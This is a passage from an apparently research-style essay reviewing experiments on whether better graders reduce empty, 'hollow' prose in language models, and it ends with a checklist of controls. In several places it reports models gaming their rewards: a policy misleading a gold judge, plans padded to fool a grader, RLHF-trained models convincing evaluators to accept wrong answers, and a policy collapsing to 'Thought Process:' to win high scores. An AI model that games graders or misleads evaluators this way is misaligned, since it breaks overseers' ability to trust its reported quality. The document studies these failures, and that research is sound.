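In practice, the estimate usually predicted an improvement even while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that this is because quality can collapse much faster than it improves, for example when a policy's outputs suddenly become incoherent or far too long. The correlation was still useful for choosing between graders built in the same way.

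They then restarted training from the original Qwen3-8B with graders saved from different rounds. All the graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the original model's stories. Training with the graders from the second and third rounds closed the full gap, but training with the first-round grader, which had learned only from the original model's stories, did not. A grader therefore has to learn from the faults that appear during training, and checking it on the original model's stories can't show whether it has.

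### What a higher expert score leaves open

Opus 4.1's instructions for grading stories include disliking "cliches, explicit philosophical musings, or other over-wrought elements", which covers much of what people mean by hollow depth in fiction. Some of the 39 points may therefore come from less hollow writing. The weak grader had the same instructions and recovered only 8% of the gap, so telling a grader to dislike hollow text is not enough to make it a good judge.

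But the same instructions also require logical coherence and a strong technical foundation, and the expert gives a single overall score. A story could therefore gain 39 points from a clearer plot and fewer contradictions while keeping every grand remark about memory. Ye and Benton do not report separate scores for these qualities.

The policy may also have learned to exploit Opus 4.1's own mistakes. In the direct run, the expert's score was both the reward and the measure of success, so exploiting any weakness in its scoring would raise both. The same problem affects the other runs, since a fine-tuned grader that copies the expert well will copy its weaknesses too. Liu and colleagues found a policy that had earned high scores from a gold judge by misleading it. This kind of score can also miss mode collapse, because the expert scores each story without seeing the other 149 that resemble it.

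A small addition would have tested this: having human readers who knew nothing about the training compare stories from before and after it, and mark every general reflection that the story's events did not support. Counting claims would work even better on the research plans, because a reader can check whether each step specifies a model, a dataset and a measure or only promises a "rigorous evaluation".

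### Research plans judged by human experts

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used human experts, but only to evaluate the finished model. The task was again to plan research. Llama 4 Maverick extracted research goals from published papers, each with a reference solution and a rubric of features that a good plan must have. Claude 4 Sonnet selected the best goal from each paper and reduced its rubric to ten items. The machine-learning set had 6,872 training goals.

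The training grader was a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It received the rubric and the reference solution, but the policy did not. For each rubric item, the grader had to list any of seven general faults in the relevant part of the plan, such as missing detail, overlooked flaws or unnecessary cost. An item counted only if that part had none of the faults. Plans longer than 750 words lost one point, the value of a perfect rubric score, because early runs had produced increasingly long plans.

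Twenty-five experts then compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 machine-learning goals. Three experts judged each pair, and each had 45 minutes per judgment.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Would lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sound | 72.5% |
| More useful overall | 70.0% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible | 36.4% |

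All three experts preferred the trained model's plan in 31 cases and the untrained model's in two. Training raised the average rating from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. This unusually careful comparison is evidence that rubric-based training can improve expert-level writing, as judged by experts.

The evidence about hollow text is mixed. The question on clarity comes closest to measuring it, since experts were told that plans should not be vague or make claims without justification. They slightly preferred the untrained model on this question, but a plan could also lose on clarity for having too many steps. In their comments, annotators described the untrained model's plans as simpler but often vague. A separate count of vague claims would have shown which model wrote more of them.

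In a smaller experiment in the same work, Goel and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B with the full grading procedure and another with a grader that checked only whether a plan addressed each rubric item, not whether it had any of the general faults. Three frontier models preferred the first copy's plans in 69.1% of comparisons overall and in 74.8% on clarity. This fits the training-signal account well, because a grader that accepts the mention of a requirement does not reward explaining how to meet it. However, the judges were models, and the first copy was trained for twice as many steps because the researchers chose each copy's stopping point by its validation score.

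Goel and colleagues describe their training as possibly "eliciting" abilities that Qwen3-30B-A3B already had. The design supports this reading, since the grader was the same model before training. But the rubrics came from research papers, so the reward still contained expert knowledge that the model might have lacked.

### Whether the gains held under stronger graders

Scores from the training grader, Qwen, kept rising throughout the main run, but scores from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger grader applying the same rubrics, stopped improving at about step 120. Plans from later in training contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suspect was fooling Qwen. On cost, Qwen's scores improved steadily while Claude's declined. The researchers used the model from step 100 for the expert study, so the 70% preference depends partly on having had a stronger grader to decide when to stop.

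Three frontier models also compared plans from the trained and untrained models, using instructions similar to the human experts'. Goel and colleagues trained a separate model for each field, and the table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model's plans.

| Field | GPT-5 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 62.2% | 51.8% | 80.0% |
| Medicine | 60.7% | 28.5% | 69.1% |
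| Recent preprints in eight fields | 55.9% | 29.3% | 64.8% |

Claude preferred the untrained model's plans about 70% of the time outside machine learning, even though its own rubric scores had determined when training stopped and the three judges' average rubric scores had risen in every field. GPT-5 and Gemini did not show this reversal, and no human experts compared the plans from medicine or the other fields, so whether those two runs count as successes depends on the choice of judge. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal in medical answers, where their judges preferred the trained model when using a rubric and the untrained model without one.

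Human experts' verdicts are also hard to use for deciding which judge to trust on individual plans. The majority vote of the three models agreed only modestly with the majority of experts (kappa 0.30).

### A reward model built from professional edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues used human expertise to build the grader. Professional writers had edited 1,282 paragraphs written by language models, removing faults such as clichés, ornate prose and unnecessary exposition. Each paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. The researchers trained a small model on 1,000 pairs of original and edited paragraphs to pick the edited version and to predict the scores.

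They tested it on 4,729 judgments from five existing collections. Its average accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's o3 and 40.9% for GPT-4o. Guessing would score 50%. The average hides differences among the individual results. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, is a useful comparison because it does not judge quality.

| Pairs to compare | Edit-based model | AI detector |
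|---|---|---|
| Human and AI text | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Stories by people and models | 80.6% | 72.6% |
| AI drafts and professional edits | 72.6% | 56.5% |
| Two human writers | 67.3% | 47.3% |
| Chatbot answers judged by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% |

A model can score well on the first collection just by recognising AI text. Without that collection, the edit-based model's average falls to 67.9%, but it still beats the detector on the other four. It also scored 67.3% on pairs where both writers were human. Spotting AI text can't explain that result, so the model has learned something about quality. On the same pairs, o3 did about equally well (67.5%), but GPT-4o scored 47.7%.

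Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to choose between edits. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B wrote 100 first drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Fine-tuned versions of the same models produced 20 edits of each draft, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. Nine experienced writers ranked that edit against the first draft and a randomly chosen edit. The selected edit had an average rank of 1.58, the random edit 2.09 and the first draft 2.26, so selecting an edit with the reward model improved the average rank more than editing alone did.

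The writers agreed with the reward model's preferences 66% of the time, and 72.2% of the time when its scores for two versions differed by more than one point. An individual writer agreed with the model only 55% of the time when the scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

This pattern is fine for selecting the best of 20 edits but could cause trouble in reinforcement learning, which Chakrabarty and colleagues did not try. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so groups with small differences would train the policy as strongly as the rest, even though the reward model ranks the texts in them little better than chance. Reinforcement learning would also keep pushing the policy towards whatever the reward model overvalues, whereas selection uses each score once and can only choose from what the editor has written.

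It is also unclear how much hollow text the model can detect. In Shaib and colleagues' study, its scores correlated only weakly with professional editors' judgments of whether text was slop. Each professional edit raises its score by about 0.2 points, so it is sensitive to small improvements in prose, but its training did not require it to check whether claims were true or supported.

The researchers also used a retrained version of the reward model to test how supplying content affects scores. With a 30-word description of what to write, language models had median scores of 4.8 to 6.6, while award-winning authors had a median of 8.9. With 150 to 200 words of detailed content, the newest models reached about 7.0 and writing students reached 8.6. Missing ideas therefore seem to explain some of the models' weakness, which fits the missing-understanding account, but most of the gap remained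 even when the ideas were supplied. The retrained reward model had learned to give published human writing high scores, so part of the remaining gap may reflect who wrote the text rather than its quality.

### Stories trained on screenwriters' preferences

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba went further and used reinforcement learning to train a 72-billion-parameter model to continue stories. Their main grader analysed two continuations in writing before choosing the better one. According to the main text, the grader's training data included more than 4,000 pairs judged by professional screenwriters, as well as pairs on which several language models agreed. According to an appendix, however, the preference data came from language models, so it is unclear how much human judgment went into the reward.

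In a test on 500 pairs labelled by screenwriters, the reasoning grader agreed with the screenwriters on 68.3%, Claude 4 Sonnet on 62.0%, and a conventional reward model that gives only a score on 54.1%. With 500 pairs, 54.1% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

The researchers then trained one policy with each grader, using the same training method. Human annotators compared the resulting stories and preferred those from the reasoning grader 62.7% of the time. This agrees with Ye and Benton's finding about graders that only predict scores, and here people judged the outcome. But the two graders also differed greatly in accuracy, so the result can't show how much the written reasoning contributed by itself.

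Human annotators also preferred the trained model's stories to those it wrote before reinforcement learning, by 72.4% to 17.5%, with the rest tied. Besides preferences, Li and colleagues at Alibaba collected ratings of coherence, creativity and engagement. None of these measures hollowness, and a story with a moving but empty final line could do well on all of them. Ye and Benton, and Goel and colleagues, did not count hollow answers either. No well-known study has trained a model on human experts' grades and reported hollowness as an outcome.

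### What OpenAI has said about writing

Companies that sell language models have more human graders and larger models than most academic groups, but they publish few details about how they reward prose. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) claimed state-of-the-art performance in writing, among other fields. In January 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than GPT-4.5. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2’s writing quality was “screwed up” by OpenAI* (2026) quotes him telling developers, "I think we just screwed that up," and attributes the decline to a deliberate decision to put technical gains first. Altman also said that even models focused on coding should "write well, too", according to Southern's *Sam Altman says OpenAI screwed up GPT-5.2 writing quality*.

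This suggests that writing can get worse while other abilities improve, which fits the view that prose depends on what training rewards. But a company can change its priorities through its data, computing budget or graders, and Altman's remarks don't show which of these was responsible. And users complained that GPT-5.2's prose was hard to read, which is a different fault from hollowness.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a more specific example of how a reward can affect word choice. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, mostly in odd metaphors. Investigators later traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage this playful style gave higher scores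 to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem.

The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI believes this happened partly because it trained the model on its own answers, so each round of answers made goblins more likely in the next. If a grader rewarded grave aphorisms in essays, the same process could spread them to emails and technical explanations.

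OpenAI could identify the responsible reward because mentions of goblins are easy to count. A similar preference for false depth would be harder to detect, because empty insights have no fixed vocabulary. The case also doesn't cleanly test whether removing the reward ends the habit. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. That model still had the habit, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress it in Codex, its coding tool.

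## Comparing with changes that leave the grader alone

OpenAI changed several things at once to get rid of its model's goblins, so we can't tell from that case which change mattered most. If a model's writing became less hollow after training with a better grader, the cause would be similarly unclear. The model might have copied the style of good prose, lost some stock phrases, or changed because of the training procedure itself. Researchers have produced each of these changes without a better grader, and some of the effects were large.

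### Fine-tuning on good books

Training a model to predict the next word in a book requires no grader. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared models with 28 expert writers, nearly all from leading creative-writing programmes in the United States. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. For each passage, they received 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the passage's intended content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

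The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each. The copy then learned to turn each description back into the author's prose. The training data left out the original passages that the writers and models had to imitate.

The expert writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No expert judged their own work. The table shows how often the two groups chose the AI passage.

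| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| Experts | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The percentages for prompted models follow from the paper's odds ratios, which can be misleading. The ratio for experts' judgments of quality was 0.13. This is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one, so it means that experts chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, not that they preferred human writing eight to one.

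*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports majority verdicts instead. Most experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs before fine-tuning and the AI passage in 62.2% afterwards. Among 131 lay judges, the AI passage's share rose from 56.0% to 68.9%. The two papers have the same ethics approval number, number of expert writers and number of pairs, so they appear to describe one experiment rather than a replication. Majority voting makes the swing look larger. If each of three independent readers has a 27% chance of choosing the AI passage, a majority chooses it only about 18% of the time.

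The comparison before and after fine-tuning isn't entirely fair. The prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o and covered 30. There were only 30 fine-tuned passages, each compared with three human ones. Still, these differences don't easily explain such a large swing among experts.

### Suppressed ability or imitation

One reading of this result is that GPT-4o could already write well, but its earlier training had given it a house style that hid the ability. Consistent with this, the AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the AI passages before fine-tuning and 3% after. Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between a passage's detector score and the experts' dislike of it; afterward, their share was indistinguishable from zero. Readers' preference for a copy was also unrelated to how much the author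 had written, as one might expect if a little training was enough to displace the house style.

The other reading is that each copy learned to imitate its author, which could explain why the gains were larger on style than on quality. Among experts, the AI passages' share rose by 45 points on style and 31 on quality. Across all readers, the typical gain for an author was 34 points on style and 13 on quality. Imitation could also explain why the size of the corpus made no difference, if a few books are enough to learn an author's style.

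Fine-tuning can also teach a model more new information than reinforcement learning can, because the model gets a target for every word instead of one score per answer. The paper's costs imply about 0.9 million to 11 million training tokens per author. Even at one bit of new information per token, the smallest corpus would supply over 100 kilobytes, about ten times the estimate for Motwani and colleagues' training run.

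An experimenter could separate the two readings by fine-tuning another copy of the model on the same amount of competent but ordinary prose. If that copy also lost its clichés, and experts liked its passages nearly as much, then moving away from the house style would explain most of the gain. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not include such a copy.

The experiment also provides little evidence about hollow depth, because the summary supplied the ideas. One fine-tuned passage in the style of the novelist Marilynne Robinson begins, "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing." In plain words, this means that wanting something is the same as having it, which is untrue, although a lonely narrator might well believe it. An expert praised the passage's rhythm, and a lay judge found a line about a berry beautiful. Nobody asked either of them whether the passage's reflections made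 sense, though that may be the wrong question to ask of fiction.

Expert judges may also have favored passages that were easy to read. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers afterwards, one said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen easier passages over more original ones. A similar experiment on hollow text would need to use essays and have experts check the claims.

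When a grader is built from good texts, such as Gunjal and colleagues' reference answers, another useful control is to fine-tune a copy of the model directly on those texts. If that copy improved as much as the one trained with the rubrics, the good examples would be enough to explain the gain, and there would be no reason to credit the grader's judgement.

### Removing stock phrases

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) worked on a narrower problem, the words and phrases that models repeat. They compared 2,000 stories by gemma-3-12b, an open-weight model from Google, with human writing. The name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as common in the model's stories, and phrases such as "felt a profound sense" were 550 times as common.

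Their first tool works while the model writes. When a banned phrase appears, the program returns to the token that started it, reduces that token's probability and has the model choose again. The new probability is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{old}} \times 10^{-10s}$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. If a user requests an essay on tapestries, the model might give "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "mural", 0.0005. With $s = 0.2$, "tapestry" falls to 0.0099. It is still about 20 times as likely as "mural", so the program lets it through. In most other contexts there are better alternatives, and the banned word loses.

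Going back so often cuts writing speed by 69% to 96%, so the researchers also trained the model to avoid the banned phrases. Each training example contains the text before a banned phrase, the token that would start the phrase and several replacements for that token. For example, training makes "Elara" less likely and "Nadia" or "Freya" more likely after "Once upon a time, Princess". Penalties keep the probabilities of all other tokens close to their old values. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the model on the same choices with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

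| Version of gemma-3-12b | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Long stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| New method, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| New method, 4,000 phrases | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 |
| New method, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

Most of the phrases disappeared, but the quality scores barely changed. Models gave all of these scores, and Paech and colleagues ask for a replication with human raters. GPT-5 judged writing quality with a rubric about formatting, coherence, repetition and overall quality. In Shaib and colleagues' study, GPT-5 missed most of the texts that editors called slop, so its nearly unchanged scores are weak evidence that readers would notice no improvement.

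The method itself gives a better reason to doubt that the text became less hollow. Training changes the token that would start a banned phrase but doesn't check what the sentence claims. The researchers also used the slower tool to ban constructions of the form "it's not X, it's Y". Such a ban might remove the opening remark about what forgetting is not from the "quiet architecture" sentence, but the rest would be just as empty.

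A copy of the model with its stock phrases suppressed is a good control because it shows how much readers' opinions improve when the obvious signs of machine writing disappear but the model has no new incentive to make sound claims. The experimenter should suppress the phrases with a method that leaves the rest of the prose intact. Almost any grader would look good compared with the DPO copy, which lost 13 points of writing quality.

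### Rewards that carry no information

Reinforcement learning can improve a model even when the rewards don't indicate which answers are better. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO. Between runs, they changed only the rule for whether an answer received a reward of 1 or 0. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test.

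| Rule for giving a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 |
| It matches the model's most common earlier answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| The answer includes a box in the required format | 13.8 |

Correct feedback added only 7.7 points more than the coin toss, about a quarter of the 29.1-point gain in the first row. Without that comparison, a reader would credit the whole gain to correct feedback.

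Shao and colleagues attribute the result to a habit the model already had. It often wrote Python code to work through a problem, although it couldn't run the code. It got 61% of answers right when it wrote code and at most 35% when it didn't. Training with coin tosses raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

A coin toss favours no particular habit, so something else must have. They suggest GRPO's clipping rule. For each token, GRPO compares its new probability with its old one and maximises

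$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the new probability divided by the old one, $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. Once $\rho$ has risen above 1.2, further positive rewards have no effect on that token, and once it has fallen below 0.8, neither do negative ones. But a token that starts at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible. Upward pushes on it always count, while downward pushes stop counting at 0.72. A token that starts at 0.02 can hit both limits. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most.

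When the researchers turned clipping off, the model didn't develop the same pattern in 650 updates. But repeated runs without clipping sometimes improved and sometimes got worse by chance, so this result doesn't settle whether clipping caused the pattern.

Later work disputes the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the gain to test problems that Qwen had seen before. It found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 but did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems the models couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) proposes instead that training with clipping and random rewards mainly changes how varied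 the model's answers are.

Memorised problems can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained two versions of the open model OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of the model's main pretraining, and the other from slightly later, when it had begun to train on more selected data. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier version gained 2.9. The difference therefore had to come from the models.

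The prompt mattered too. In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every training question with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, no run got above 23%. The best run can be far from typical, so an experimenter should compare averages. *Checking the Checkers* describes the cause of these gains as an open question.

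These experiments tested models on mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong. Random rewards may do much less for essays. In the reasoning experiment with self-written criteria, random scores brought no improvement. But if GRPO can strengthen a common habit without useful feedback, it might make essays plainer or shorter in the same way.

The four-arm design includes a copy with random rewards. A stricter version would shuffle the strong grader's scores among the answers to each prompt. If four answers earned 8, 6, 4 and 2, they might get 4, 8, 2 and 6 instead. The size and spread of the rewards stay the same, but the scores no longer depend on quality. Only the difference between the strong arm and the copy trained on shuffled scores should count as the effect of the grader's judgement.

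A better prompt might also produce the same improvement as training. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", it solved 64.4% of the MATH-500 problems without any further training, 15 percentage points more than before. Irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could also help. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed the baselines in several reinforcement-learning papers, argue that a trained model should at least beat what the original model achieves with ordinary prompting techniques. A comparison on questions about forgetting should therefore include the untrained model prompted with an instruction such as "explain the mechanism, give an example and leave out aphorisms".

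A result that appears only in Qwen models could reflect what that family learned in pretraining. Of the 46 training studies in *Checking the Checkers*, 44 used a Qwen model, as did most of the experiments on rubrics and writing.

### Before and after ordinary preference training

Comparing a model before and after ordinary preference training can test whether a poor grader makes its text more hollow. The model's knowledge should be about the same at both points, so a lack of understanding can't easily explain an increase in hollow text.

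*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), is an early experiment of this kind. After training on human feedback, their models became better at convincing time-limited evaluators, but no better at reading comprehension or programming, the tasks being tested. The evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often. This is close to the mechanism behind hollow depth, since the reward made answers look better without improving them.

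Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied empty text more directly in *Machine Bullshit*. They counted four kinds of misleading language, one of which, empty rhetoric, is flowery wording that adds no substance. They also defined an index of indifference to truth:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|$$

where $r$ is the correlation between how likely the model thinks a statement is and whether it asserts the statement. The index is 0 if the model's assertions follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. Training on human feedback made such language more common, and prompts for step-by-step reasoning increased empty rhetoric in particular. The index itself doesn't measure hollowness, because a model can sincerely assert something trivial. The count of empty rhetoric is the more relevant result.

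More recent experiments have mostly used models as graders, but they show how far the process can go. *Checking the Checkers* describes a policy trained with a judge that readily gave high scores because of an answer's opening words. In the end, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. In a third experiment, a policy trained against a model that scores reasoning steps lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its answers, so that share of the apparent improvement depended on wording.

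The same review also reports that training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time made a policy worse, while training with judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. This fits the training-signal account, although the thresholds may differ for prose. Thomas's comparison of Llama-3 before and after preference training also supports the account, but only weakly.

Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead, because a model fresh from pretraining often writes clumsily or wanders off the question, and clumsy text rarely seems deep. Its answers could become more hollow after preference training only because they became fluent enough to impress a reader. The experimenter should therefore start from a copy already trained on examples to answer questions, and count sound claims as well as hollow answers.

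### A checklist of controls

Few research groups would have the resources to run every control below. The copy with shuffled scores should come first, because it controls for everything the training procedure does by itself. The rewriting test needs the fewest resources because it involves no further training. Someone rewrites the answers from every arm in the same plain style before experts compare them.

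| Rival explanation | Control | Result that counts against the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Any further training reduces hollowness | Shuffle the strong grader's scores within each prompt and repeat the run several times | The strong arm beats the average of the shuffled runs |
| A simple cue is enough | Reward one copy only for a cue, such as brevity or the words "for example" | The strong arm makes more sound claims at the same length |
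| Only stock phrases disappeared | Suppress them in an otherwise untrained copy | Experts find fewer hollow answers in the strong arm |
| The model learned a better style | Rewrite all answers in the same plain style | The strong arm keeps its lead |
| Good examples did the work | Fine-tune one copy on the reference texts behind the rubrics | The strong arm does better on new topics |
| The untrained model had a poor prompt | Put the grader's general advice, without any facts, in its prompt | The strong arm still writes fewer hollow answers |
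| The model had seen the test questions | Write new questions after the model's release | The gain is about as large on the new questions |
| The effect is peculiar to one model family | Repeat the main arms with a model from another family | The strong arm leads in both |
| The grader taught the model the subject | Ask follow-up questions before and after training | The model already answered them well before training |
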